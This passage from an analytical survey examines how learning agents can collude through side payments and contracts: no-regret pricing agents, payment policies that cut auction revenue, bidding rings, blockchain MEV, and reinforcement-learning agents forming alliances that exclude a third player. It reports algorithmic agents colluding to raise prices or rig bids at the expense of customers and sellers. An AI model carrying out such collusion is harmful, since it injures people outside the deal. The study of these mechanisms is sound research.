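A rational player, unlike a learning agent, has to know about an offer, believe it, and predict how everyone else will respond to all the offers.

### Learners that avoid dominated actions

A theorem in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) appears to rule out collusion for a large class of learning agents. The paper begins with a well-known simulation in which Q-learning agents set prices for two competing sellers and usually captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. When Nisan and Zerah put two standard no-regret algorithms in the same market, with 15 possible prices and a million rounds, prices settled at the competitive level.

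The no-regret property alone does not explain this. Nisan and Zerah prove that no-regret learners can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a market where every customer must buy from one of two sellers. In their construction, both sellers charge the same high price in most rounds and a far higher one in a few rare rounds, with frequencies chosen so that each kind of round brings in half the profit. No fixed price would have earned a seller more, because a low price would have forfeited most of the profit from the rare rounds and a very high price would have lost the customers in ordinary rounds. No-regret learners cannot sustain cooperation this way in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better in every round.

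A stronger property does rule out such collusion. Let $r^s(a)$ be the reward that action *a* would have brought in round *s*. An action *a* is δ-empirically dominated by another action $a'$ up to round *t* if

$$\left| \{\, 1 \le s \le t : r^s(a) \ge r^s(a') \,\} \right| \le \delta t.$$

In words, $a$ has done at least as well as $a'$ in at most a fraction δ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if it almost never plays such actions when δ is small enough. Many standard algorithms qualify, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have earned more, and algorithms that minimize internal regret. For each action they have used, the latter compare what it earned with what another action would have earned in the same rounds.

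Nisan and Zerah prove that when domination-avoiding agents play each other in a finite game, they almost never end up playing any action that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove. The agents first abandon any action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the others do. Once those actions are gone, more actions become worse than an alternative against everything that remains, so the agents abandon those too. In the pricing game, this process eliminates every price more than two grid steps from the competitive one. The theorem need not apply to Q-learning agents, because they look ahead to the price war that a price cut may bring. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of their result.

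Payments are a different kind of limitation, since the theorem applies to whatever rewards the agents actually receive. Take the two sellers from the earlier cartel example, who earn 2 each at high prices, 1 each at low prices, and 3 and 0 when one undercuts the other. Domination-avoiding agents learn to charge the low price, which is dominant. Now let each seller's user promise the other 1.1 whenever the other charges the high price:

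| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| High price | 2, 2 | 1.1, 1.9 |
| Low price | 1.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

The high price is now dominant, so the same theorem that ruled out collusion before now implies that both agents will charge the high price in almost every round. Since each seller pays the other 1.1, the payments cancel out, and an auditor who looked only at net balances would not see them. The users have little reason to back out, because neither can gain more than 0.1 per round by changing its own policy, and the gain gets smaller as the promised payments get closer to 1.

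So the theorem protects buyers only when sellers cannot pay each other. A regulator who required sellers to use domination-avoiding algorithms would also need to control payments between sellers, because these algorithms respond to them so reliably. Kolumbus and colleagues similarly conclude that other proposed tests of whether an algorithm resists collusion are not sufficient once agents can transfer money.

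### How much the assumptions matter

Users in the model choose their policies only once, which keeps the mathematics simple because the agents face a fixed game. Real users could adjust their payments every hour, and a theorem about a fixed game would then no longer apply directly. Learning agents would also respond late to each change, since old rewards continue to affect what they do.

That delay gives the payer a way to cheat. The promises that Monderer and Tennenholtz study work because the players trust the payer. A learning agent relies on past payments instead, and will go on cooperating for a while after they stop. Suppose the column agent in the lopsided prisoner's dilemma compares the total reward each action would have earned, and the row user has paid 0.05 more than necessary for 1,200 rounds. Cooperation is then ahead by 60 points. If the payments stop, that lead shrinks by 1/3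 of a point per round, so the agent takes about 180 rounds to return to defecting. Until then the row user gets the full 2 per round without paying anything. A payer has a reason to keep its promise if it expects many more rounds, but not if it is about to leave the market.

A does not need to know that B's loss is exactly 2, because any payment between 2 and 5 leaves both better off. When the margin is narrower, the payer may be able to learn the other agent's payoffs by experimenting. Raising the payment until the agent switches is unreliable with a learner that still responds to earlier payments. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works against any no-regret learner. The payer keeps adjusting its payments to minimize the agent's total reward, while the agent tries to maximize it. These efforts balance only when the payments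 exactly offset the agent's preferences between its actions, so the average payments reveal those preferences.

However, the payer in this result has advantages an ordinary user lacks. It stands outside the game, observes what every agent does, and can send each agent signals. The number of rounds it needs also grows with the number of possible joint actions, which is ten billion for ten agents with ten actions each. The result makes it plausible that a user could learn its rivals' payoffs in a small game, but does not prove it.

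The results also assume a very long game. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proves that a payer with a fixed total budget cannot reliably steer no-regret agents if the game goes on long enough. A no-regret learner's total regret may keep growing slowly, so in a long enough game an agent can ignore the entire budget and still be a no-regret learner. If the target is an equilibrium, a budget that grows slowly with the number of rounds, $T$, is enough. In games where each agent moves once per round, both the average payment and the distance from the target then shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. Leaving aside constants that depend on the game, that is about 0.03 after a million rounds, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Bidding agents can play a million rounds in an hour, but firms that renegotiate once a year would never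 play that many. If the target is not an equilibrium, as with A and B's joint action, the payer has to keep paying in every round.

Steering is harder when a round consists of several moves and the payer sees only the moves agents made, not what they would have done had play gone differently. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that a constant limit on the payment per round is then too low for some games. Steering works if the limit can grow with the length of the game, but the error shrinks only as $T^{-1/8}$ in the number of rounds $T$, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

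## Payments between bidders at the seller's expense

When bidders in an auction pay each other, the seller is the third party. Kolumbus and colleagues use auctions as their main case study and prove what a seller can lose when the users of no-regret bidding agents can give those agents payment policies.

Their auctions sell one item per round, and the highest bid wins. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 0.8. In the second-price auction, neither can do better than bidding its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins. If both bid this way, the first bidder wins and pays 0.8. In the first-price auction, the first bidder wants to bid just enough to win, so competition also brings the price to about 0.8. An English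 auction, in which bidders openly raise their bids, works much like a second-price auction because the price stops rising when the second-last bidder drops out.

### How human bidding rings pay their members

If the second bidder stays away, the price falls from 0.8 to zero. The first bidder saves 0.8, but the second has no reason to stay away unless it gets a share. Bidders who agree not to compete form a bidding ring. Side payments compensate the members who hold back. They also help the ring find out which member values the item most.

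*Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) describes a scheme that does both. Before the auction, an organizer pays each ring member a fixed sum and collects a sealed bid from each. Only the highest bidder in the ring then competes seriously in the auction. If it wins at a price below the ring's second-highest bid, it pays the difference to the organizer, and on average these payments cover the fixed sums. Members have no reason to lie about their values, since this "knockout" is a kind of second-price auction. The ring gains only when it contains the two bidders who value the item most, because otherwise an outside bidder sets the price anyway.

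Until 1997, eleven stamp dealers in New York ran a knockout, a private auction among themselves. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) reconstructs the payments for one lot. Three members had bid $9,000, $8,000 and $7,500 in the knockout, and the ring then won the lot for $6,750. The top bidder kept the stamps and paid $437.50 to the second and $187.50 to the third. A fourth member had bid $5,100, less than the auction price, and got nothing.

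Since a higher knockout bid brought a larger payment, members bid more than the stamps were worth to them. The winning knockout bid was also the ring's limit in the real auction, so the ring sometimes pushed the price above its competitive level. Asker estimates that the ring lowered the price in only 27% of the auctions it won, and by an average of 17% when it did. Bidders outside the ring probably lost at least as much as the sellers. At least one member said he had joined for the side payments rather than to get cheap stamps.

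Rings can collude without payments if they have many contracts to divide. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) compares two groups of dairies that rigged bids for school milk contracts in the 1980s. The Florida group paid members for holding back, and its members' market shares moved up and down from year to year. The Texas group, which apparently made no payments, divided more than a hundred contracts a year so that each member's share stayed roughly constant. Pesendorfer proves that with many contracts, a ring without payments can do almost as well as one with them. With a single item, a ring without payments can do little better than pick the winner at random. But sharing contracts depends on members looking ahead to their next turn, which no-regret agents don't do.

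The losses can fall on people who take no part in the bidding. At foreclosure auctions in Northern California, investors chose who would win each house, then held a private auction near the courthouse steps to decide who would keep it and how much the others would be paid. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Real Estate Investor Sentenced to 30 Months in Prison for Rigging Bids* explains that the money from such sales pays off the mortgage and other debts on the house, and the homeowner gets the rest. The money the ring saved therefore came from creditors and homeowners.

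### Second-price auctions

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in a second-price auction, bidders who use no-regret agents can drive the seller's revenue to zero in the long run. Under their payment policy, which needs no knockout, only the bidder with the highest value pays other bidders, and the payments are very small.

Take the values 1 and 0.8 again. The first user's policy has two rules:

1. If agent 1 bids exactly 1, it pays agent 2 an amount of 0.05 when agent 2 bids zero, and nothing otherwise.
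2. If agent 1 bids anything else, it pays agent 2 the maximum allowed, say 5.

The second rule commits agent 1 to its high bid. Without it, agent 1 would do equally well with any winning bid, so its bid might drift below 0.8, and agent 2 could then learn to win. The table shows what agent 1 gets in each case, where *b* is agent 2's bid and agent 1 wins ties.

| Agent 2's bid | Agent 1 bids 1 | Agent 1 wins with another bid | Agent 1 loses with another bid |
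|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.95 | −4 | cannot happen |
| Above 0, at most 1 | 1 − *b* | 1 − *b* − 5 | −5 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 1 − *b* − 5 | −5 |

Bidding 1 is agent 1's best action in every row, which makes it dominant, so agent 1 learns to bid 1 almost always. Agent 2 could outbid agent 1, but it would then pay 1 for an item worth 0.8 to its user. If it loses with a positive bid, it gets nothing, and if it bids zero, it collects 0.05, so it learns to bid zero. The second-highest bid is then zero, and agent 1 pays the seller nothing for the item.

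| | First user | Second user | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid their true values | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| With the payment policy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

The second user cannot do better by paying agent 1 to bid lower. Agent 1 can always get at least 0.95 by bidding 1. For any other bid, rule 2 costs it 5, and the second user can pay it at most 5, which would only offset that loss. Agent 1 then earns at most 1 when it wins and nothing when it loses, so it will use such a bid only if the bid wins at least 95% of the time. Agent 2 can then win at most 5% of the rounds, which is worth at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 per round, less than the 0.05 it gets for bidding zero. The first user could gain a little by offering less than 0.05, so the policies form an equilibrium only up to that small amount.

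The theorem covers any number of bidders and any no-regret algorithm, provided that the two highest values differ. With more than two bidders, the first user splits the small payment among all the others. The seller earns revenue only while the agents are still learning. The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, but not whether users would find it.

The comparison with 0.8 also overstates the price without side payments. Once agent 1 reliably outbids agent 2, agent 2 loses with any bid up to 0.8 and has no reason to prefer a bid of 0.8 to one of 0.3. No-regret agents therefore settle at prices somewhat below 0.8 even if they don't pay each other. Against that lower baseline, side payments reduce the seller's revenue by less, but they still eliminate all of it.

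### First-price auctions

A first-price auction is harder to rig because the ring's chosen winner has to lower its own bid to benefit, and another member can easily beat a low bid. Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues, in *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants*, show that a ring can still work in such an auction, but they agree with the usual view that these rings are more complex and easier to disrupt.

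Kolumbus and colleagues need a narrower class of learners for this case, called mean-based learners, which almost never choose an action that would have earned clearly less so far than some other action. Many standard no-regret algorithms have this property, including multiplicative weights. If the two users' values are 1 and 0.5 and neither user pays the other, such agents can settle only at a price of 0.5. The user with the higher value then gains 0.5 and the other gains nothing. Neither user can do better by giving their own agent a false value.

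Paying agent 2 to bid zero every time would not help the first user. If agent 1 also bid zero, agent 2 could win the item for almost nothing and gain 0.5, so the first user would have to pay 0.5 per round, exactly what it saves on the price. A smaller payment leaves agent 2 bidding some of the time. If the first user pays $\eta$ whenever agent 2 bids zero, it earns

$$0.5 + \eta\,(0.5 - \eta),$$

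which is highest at $\eta = 0.25$. With that payment, the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 bid at most $x$ are

$$F_1(x) = \frac{0.25}{0.5 - x}, \qquad G_2(x) = \frac{0.75}{1 - x}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 0.25.$$

So agent 1 bids zero half the time, agent 2 bids zero three quarters of the time, and neither ever bids more than 0.25. To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose agent 2 makes a positive bid $x$. It wins with probability $F_1(x)$, so its expected gain is $F_1(x)(0.5 - x) = 0.25$, the same as its payment for bidding zero. Agent 1 likewise expects to earn $G_2(x)(1 - x) = 0.75$ from any bid between 0 and 0.25. It pays agent 2 0.25 in three quarters of the rounds, which leaves it with 0.5625 on average.

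The weaker bidder now wins sometimes. Its share of the rounds is the probability that agent 2's bid is the higher one:

$$\int_0^{0.25} F_1(x)\,G_2'(x)\,dx = \int_0^{0.25} \frac{0.25}{0.5 - x}\cdot\frac{0.75}{(1 - x)^2}\,dx \approx 0.179.$$

The seller's revenue is the average value created per round minus what the bidders take. The item is worth 0.5 less when the weaker bidder wins, so the average value falls from 1 to $1 - 0.5 \times 0.179 \approx 0.910$. The bidders take 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125 of that, which leaves about 0.098 for the seller.

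| | First user | Second user | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 for each zero bid | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.910 |

The seller loses about 80% of its revenue. About 9% of the total value is also lost, which is close to the largest loss this kind of policy can cause for any pair of values.

The figures for the weaker bidder's share and for revenue assume that the two agents' bids are independent. Learning agents respond to the same history, so their bids are correlated. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this correlation doesn't change either agent's distribution of bids or either user's payoff, but it could change how often agent 2 wins. If agent 2 wins a share $q$ of the rounds, revenue is $0.1875 - 0.5q$, so the seller gets at most 0.1875.

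In simulations, agent 2 won about as often as the formula predicts. Kolumbus and colleagues ran 100,000 first-price auctions between agents that used Hedge, a version of multiplicative weights. With values of 1 and 0.5 and a payment of 0.25, the agents' bids closely followed the two distributions above. The winning shares also matched the predictions in runs with other pairs of values. Two other learning algorithms gave similar results, and individual runs differed very little. The experimenters set the payment, so the simulations test how agents respond to a payment policy, not whether users would choose one.

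### Two bidders and more than two

For first-price auctions, the proof that someone gains by introducing payments covers any number of bidders with mean-based agents, but the proof that every equilibrium leaves both bidders better off and the seller worse off covers only two bidders.

Even for two bidders, the figure of 0.098 describes the case where the first user pays 0.25 for each zero bid and the second user pays nothing, not every equilibrium. In any equilibrium the first user must get at least 0.5625, because it could always switch to that payment policy and return whatever the other side paid it. The second user must get something too, and the item is worth at most 1, so all that is certain is that the seller gets less than 0.4375, down from 0.5.

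A third bidder partly protects the seller. Suppose it values the item at 0.3 and receives no payment. If the other two bid less than 0.3, the third can win at a profit, so their bids fall only to 0.3. The first user's best payment drops to 0.1, and its payoff rises only from 0.5 to about 0.514. All winning bids are then between 0.3 and 0.4. In a second-price auction, a third bidder does not protect the seller. The strongest agent's high bid keeps the others from winning at a profit, so each will accept a tiny payment to bid zero.

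### What a seller can do

Kolumbus and colleagues do not model a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller keeps the item. Their argument still works in the second-price example with a reserve of 0.5. Agent 2 bids zero, agent 1 wins, and the seller gets 0.5 instead of nothing. In a first-price auction, a reserve should limit how low the bids can go, much as the unpaid third bidder does.

Graham and Marshall show that the best reserve rises with the size of the ring. Suppose each of *K* bidders has a value equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the item is worth nothing to the seller, and all the bidders have joined the ring. The seller in effect faces one buyer, whose value is the highest of the *K* values. A reserve of $r$ brings in $r(1 - r^K)$ on average, which is highest at

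$$r = (K + 1)^{-1/K}.$$

The seller's best reserve price against a ring is 0.58 for two bidders and 0.79 for ten, compared with 0.5 for any number of competing bidders. With two bidders, the seller then earns 0.385 on average, not far below the 0.417 it could earn if they competed. But the item goes unsold a third of the time, so some honest buyers would go without it if the seller wrongly suspected a ring.

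A seller that runs the same auction thousands of times can also learn from the bids. In the second-price equilibrium, agent 1 bids its user's true value of 1 in almost every round. A seller that noticed this could raise the reserve to just under 1 and earn more than it would from honest competition. Agent 1's user would then have a reason to change its policy. The theorems don't cover this interaction between seller and bidders, because they assume the auction's rules are fixed.

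Hiding the bids is another option, since both payment policies depend on what the other agent bids. It won't work in a second-price auction with two bidders, because the winner pays the other agent's bid and so learns it. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid and learns only that the other agent bid no more than that. The first user could respond by paying 0.25 whenever agent 2 loses, whatever it bid. Agent 2 would then stop competing at any price above 0.25, and agent 1 would win at 0.25. Including the payment, the first user would spend 0.5 per round, as much as before, so it would have no reason to offer this payment. Agents that can prove to each other what they bid could still use the original payment policies.

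First-price rings are also vulnerable to bids under a false name. Leyton-Brown and colleagues find that their ring breaks down if members can secretly enter extra bids. The same tactic works against the payment policy, because agent 2 could bid zero under its own name, collect 0.25, and bid 0.26 under another name to win an item worth 0.5. Agent 1 would have to raise its bids in response. The tactic fails in the second-price example, because the second name would still have to outbid agent 1 and pay 1.

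*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) proposes that the seller use machine learning to predict which bidders are colluding. The seller then makes price offers to one bidder at a time, starting with those it expects to be honest, and offers suspected colluders only what remains. The method's usefulness depends on how accurate the predictions are, and hidden transfers between software agents may leave little evidence to base them on.

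### Trading bots and block producers

Kolumbus and colleagues note that programs on blockchains already pay to influence a market. A blockchain records transactions in batches called blocks. Computers called validators (miners on some systems) decide which transactions go into the next block and in what order. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from including, excluding or reordering transactions.

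In a sandwich attack, a bot spots someone's pending order to buy a token. The bot buys first, which pushes the price up, and sells after the victim has bought at the higher price. The attack works only if the three transactions run in that order, so the bot has a reason to pay whoever controls the order. Traders on Ethereum lose about $60 million a year to such attacks, according to research cited in Coin-Turk's *Ethereum’da 7,5 milyon dolarlık şaşırtan kayıp! Bu saldırının arkasında ne var?*. Between November 2024 and October 2025 there were 60,000 to 90,000 attacks a month, and one bot accounted for about 70% of them.

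Some payments go outside the system's fee rules. On the Solana blockchain, validators have reportedly been selling early access to the trades they receive, at prices starting around $1,000 a month. Wise (2026), in *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades*, attributes the finding to an investigation by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs. These deals have the same structure as the earlier example, with the bot's owner as A, the validator as B and the ordinary trader as C. The auction theorems do not cover them, because the validator sells the block space and profits from the deal, whereas the seller in the theorems loses.

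IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has said that control over transaction order allows conduct that would count as manipulative and unlawful in traditional markets, according to Blockworks' *Global securities regulator calls out MEV in DeFi, highlighting ‘unlawful’ nature*. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin supports a technical remedy, which is to encrypt pending transactions so that validators would have no early information to sell.

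### Fee rules that resist side contracts

Blockchain designers have studied side payments more systematically than most auctioneers, because users and miners can easily make private deals. Users bid for space in a block by offering fees. Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, defines an off-chain agreement as a deal in which a group of users and a miner set the users' official bids, the payments between them outside the system, and the transactions the miner will include. A fee rule resists such agreements if no group can gain by making one.

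One defence is to burn, or destroy, part of the fee so that nobody receives it. Roughgarden's *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) explains that when users and a miner collude, fees paid to the miner stay within the group, but burned fees are a loss to it. If a transaction costs 10 and the system burns 6, a private deal can redistribute only the remaining 4.

The group must also have no influence over how much the system burns. If the system burned users' entire bids, they could officially bid zero, privately tell the miner what they would have bid, and pay the miner 75% of that amount. The miner would receive this payment instead of nothing, and the users would save 25%. Ethereum avoids this by basing the burned part on how full earlier blocks were.

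*Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) studies transaction fee rules under which users do best by bidding their true values, and a miner and a single user cannot gain from a side contract. It proves that if block space is limited, the only such rule never confirms any transaction and pays the miner nothing. This holds even if the rule is randomized.

*Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) instead requires only that a miner cannot earn more by running its own private auction for space in the block. A second-price auction that uses cryptography can meet this requirement while keeping bidding simple. According to *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), only fixed prices with carefully chosen burns can do so without cryptography or randomness.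 Even those need unlimited block space and advance knowledge of how users' values are distributed.

*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) argues that fee rules described as "side contract proof" resist only a limited class of contracts, and that the term should require resistance to any commitment to a strategy. A payment policy is such a commitment. A rule that stops a miner from profiting from a private deal with one user may still let one user pay another to bid zero.

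## Contracts between reinforcement learning agents

In the auction results, users write the payment policies and the agents only respond to them. Reinforcement learning agents can also learn to make their own agreements. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, two agents learned to make agreements that excluded a third from a prize.

### The Gifting game

Three players start with five chips each, and each player has a different colour. On its turn, a player must give a chip of its own colour to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, no player has any chips of its own colour left. The player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

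Players can't keep their own chips, so they can only finish with chips that others gave them. If everyone discards, all three finish with none and get 1/3 each. Nobody can gain by giving a chip away when the others discard, so this is an equilibrium. Two players who swapped chips would get 1/2 each, but either would get more by accepting chips and giving none back.

When Hughes and colleagues trained three independent learners on this game, the learners soon stopped giving gifts and ended in a three-way draw. They then replaced one learner with a bot that copied another's actions. The learner being copied learned that the bot returned its gifts, and the two shared the prize while the third player got nothing. So a learner could cooperate with a partner that reliably reciprocated, even though the learners did not become such partners for each other.

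The contract channel solves this. At every step, each agent either offers nothing or names a partner, an action it promises to take and an action it wants in return. Matching offers bind both agents. A separate output of the agent's neural network chooses the offers and is trained on the same game rewards as the agent's moves, so nobody has to program the agents to form an alliance. When two agents had this channel and the third didn't, the two exchanged chips and got 1/2 each, and the third got 0.

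With the channel open to all three, the agents competed for partners. They discarded less and signed more contracts, and their rewards fluctuated throughout training. In 50 games played after training, players that signed more tended to finish with more chips. But the prize is always 1, so three equally able agents that are left out equally often still average 1/3 each, the same as without contracts.

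These contracts fix actions and transfer no reward, so they are not side payments. Hughes and colleagues also present the alliances as a success. They compare the flow of chips, which is zero until agents can make contracts, to gross domestic product, though they warn that the model is only a toy. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because chips matter only for deciding who gets the prize, and the total reward is 1 whether or not any chips change hands. The two allies gain 1/6 each, all of it from the third player.

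### How often distrust protects a third player

Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma that two players face once the behaviour of everyone else is fixed. To see how common these are, they generated 1,000 random games in which three players each choose between two actions and divide a prize of 1. If all three choose the same action, they split the prize equally. Otherwise, the player who chose differently from the other two gets a randomly set share that depends on the action it chose, and the others split the rest.

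In each game, one player was stubborn and chose the first action with a fixed probability. The experimenters tried 11 probabilities from 0 to 1 and checked whether the other two players then faced a social dilemma. In 54% of the games, at least one of these probabilities produced a dilemma. Only 12% of those games met a stricter definition, under which mutual cooperation must also beat taking turns exploiting each other.

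In the three-player game Matching, each player goes left or right. If all three go the same way, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose one stubborn player always goes left. The other two do best if they both go right, but a player who goes right alone gets nothing. In simulations, the learners ended up going left unless they started at the best solution.

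In Odd One Out, the player who chooses differently takes the whole prize. If one player always chooses left, the other two could average 3/8 of the prize each by independently choosing left with probability 3/4. The learners instead drifted towards always choosing right, which gave the whole prize to the player who always chose left.

Since the prize is fixed, two players can both gain only if the third loses. The 54% can therefore be read as the share of these games in which a third player benefits because the other two cannot trust each other. The third player loses this protection when the other two can make contracts. The figure shouldn't be applied to markets or computer networks, because it describes one family of small random games, and Hughes and colleagues note that games with a fixed total are rare.

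### Teaching agents to keep a contract

The looser version of the channel, which only fines agents for breaking a contract, was harder to learn. An agent can avoid the fine by keeping its contracts or by never signing any. Early in training, agents act at random, so they break most of the contracts they sign and learn that signing leads to fines. They stop making offers before they learn to play competently.

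Hughes and colleagues got around this problem by forcing agents to sign some contracts during training. At each step, the environment picked a random contract between two agents that were free to make one, and made each of them offer it with a probability of at least one half. This gave the agents regular practice with contracts, and they learned that they could fulfil them. At first they signed agreements to discard, which only committed them to what they were already doing. Later they discovered contracts to exchange gifts, and in the resulting alliances two agents got 1/2 each and the third got nothing. These agents gave fewer chips than agents whose contracts the environment enforced directly, probably because partners still sometimes broke their contracts.

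### Replacing promised actions with payments

A contract over actions must specify what each party will do in every situation that matters. Willis and colleagues consider this a burden, especially if agents have to pay to write a new contract at every step. They see the same problem with payments for individual actions, so in their proposal agents commit only once, before the game.

Payments could produce the same alliance in the Gifting game without fixing anyone's actions. Suppose each player has one chip, players 1, 2 and 3 move in that order, and player 3 discards. If player 1 gives its chip to player 2, player 2 can either give a chip back and get 1/2, or discard and win the whole prize. Player 1 expects player 2 to discard, so it gives nothing.

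Now suppose players 1 and 2 sign a contract under which player 2 must pay 0.6 to player 1 if player 2 accepts a chip and gives none back. Player 2 would keep only 0.4 by discarding, so it gives a chip back and never has to pay. The two share the prize, and player 3 gets nothing.

Researchers had combined learning with binding side payments before this. Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, worked with the coco value, short for "cooperative/competitive", which says how two players should divide what they can earn together. The players choose the joint action $a$ with the highest total payoff, and a side payment then gives player 1

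$$\max_a \frac{u_1(a) + u_2(a)}{2} + V\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{2}\right),$$

where $V$ is the most player 1 can guarantee itself in a contest over half the difference between their payoffs. Player 2 gets half the total minus $V$.

In the lopsided prisoner's dilemma, the highest total payoff is 2, reached when the row player defects and the column player cooperates. Neither player can guarantee a higher payoff than the other, so $V$ is zero and each should get 1. The row player therefore pays the column player 1. Under the payment policy in Kolumbus and colleagues' model, the column player got just over 1/3 for cooperating, because its agent could not bargain.

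Sodomka and colleagues extended the coco value to games with many steps and proved that a simple variant of Q-learning converges to it. According to Hughes and colleagues, the algorithm achieved the highest total reward in a range of small simulated worlds. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends learned side payments to games with more than two players.

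An algorithm with this guarantee is a good way to resolve a dilemma between two players, but it is dangerous to give to two competitors because it maximizes only the total of their own rewards. If the two sellers in the cartel example ran Coco-Q with enforceable agreements, they would charge high prices and earn 2 each, however much their customers lost.

### A theorem for contracts that everyone signs

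Christoffersen and colleagues, in the paper that also appeared as *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), proved a stronger result for any number of agents. One agent proposes a contract, any other can veto it, and transfers can depend on the state of the game as well as on the agents' actions. If the game is fully observed and the choice of contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game. Socially optimal means that the agents' total reward is as high as it can be.

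The reasoning starts from what each agent would get without a contract. Write $d_i$ for that amount and $W^*$ for the highest total reward the agents can reach, and let agent 1 be the proposer. No other agent will sign a contract that gives it less than $d_i$. If the agents sign a contract that leads to a total of $W$, agent 1 can therefore keep at most

$$W - \sum_{i \neq 1} d_i.$$

Agent 1 gains most when $W$ is as large as possible, since the amount it must leave for the others doesn't depend on $W$. It can propose a contract with a plan that reaches $W^*$, a payoff slightly above $d_i$ for each other agent $i$, and a heavy fine for departing from the plan. The others sign the contract and follow the plan. A contract with a lower total can't be part of an equilibrium, because agent 1 would gain by proposing this one instead.

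In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 without a contract, and the highest combined payoff is 4. The proposer can therefore take almost 3 and leave the other player just over 1. The contract with a payment of 1.5 for defecting is fairer because it gives them 2 each, but a proposer that can choose any contract has no reason to offer it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that contracts of this type can rule out inefficient outcomes and still distribute the gains very unequally.

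The result depends partly on requiring consent. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this requirement with Jackson and Wilkie's model, in which players make one-sided promises that do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When some of those affected cannot sign

We can add customers to the cartel example to see how the theorem applies to an outsider. Suppose that, compared with low prices, customers lose 3 in total if both sellers charge the high price and 1.5 if only one does.

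| | Sellers' total | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the low price | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One charges the high price | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both charge the high price | 4 | −3 | 1 |

If only the two sellers can sign, the theorem implies that they will sign a contract that leads to high prices, since that outcome maximizes their total. It is the worst of the three outcomes for everyone combined. If the customers also have to sign, the highest total is 2, so prices stay low. The sellers can't buy the customers' agreement to high prices, because the sellers would gain 2 and the customers would lose 3.

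| What the theorem assumes | Why the proof needs it | If only the sellers sign |
|---|---|---|
| One agent makes the proposal | It keeps all the surplus, so it wants the largest total | Holds |
| The choice of contracts is rich enough | A fine can deter any departure from the plan | Holds |
| The game is fully observed | The terms can depend on what happened | Holds |
| Any affected party can veto | Nobody ends up worse off than without the contract | Fails for customers |
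| The total includes everyone affected | The proposer has to take every loss into account | Fails for customers |

The last two assumptions both fail because the customers are not among the agents in the game. The other three still hold, but here they hurt the customers, because a richer choice of contracts and better observation make it easier for the sellers to enforce the cartel. The theorem is still correct, since it guarantees only the highest total reward for the agents in the game.

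Even this prediction is less certain if the outsider can respond to what the signers do. For example, customers who buy elsewhere change how much the sellers gain from high prices. The theorem covers a contract among all the players in a game, so it applies directly to a subset of them only if everyone else's behaviour is fixed.

A veto also protects an outsider only relative to what would happen if it refused. Suppose the sellers have already signed their cartel contract, and it stays in force unless all three parties sign a new one. Each seller now gets 2 without the new contract, and the customers get −3. One seller can propose to restore low prices if the customers pay almost 3. It keeps nearly

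$$W^* - d_{\text{other seller}} - d_{\text{customers}} = 2 - 2 + 3 = 3,$$

while the other seller still gets about 2 and the customers still lose about 3. Everyone has signed, the total is back at its highest value, and the customers are hardly better off than under the cartel. To protect them, the designer would have to give them a veto before the sellers can make a contract of their own.

In the Gifting game, a contract signed by all three players achieves nothing. Their total payoff is always 1, so every outcome is socially optimal by this measure. A player that gets 1/3 without a contract will veto anything worse, and no contract can give all three players more. Two players can gain, however, if they can sign a contract without the third.

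If all three could make contracts in pairs and also transfer reward, no division of the prize would be secure. Let their shares be $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Any two players can take the whole prize together, so to be content each pair would need a combined share of at least 1. Adding up these requirements for the three pairs gives

$$2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) \ge 3,$$

but the shares add up to 1, so the left side is only 2. If two players have split the prize equally, for instance, the one left out can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4. Whoever signs first and cannot back out wins, so being left out may depend on little more than speed. A rule that no contract takes effect until all three have signed would prevent this.

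### Training agents to write contracts

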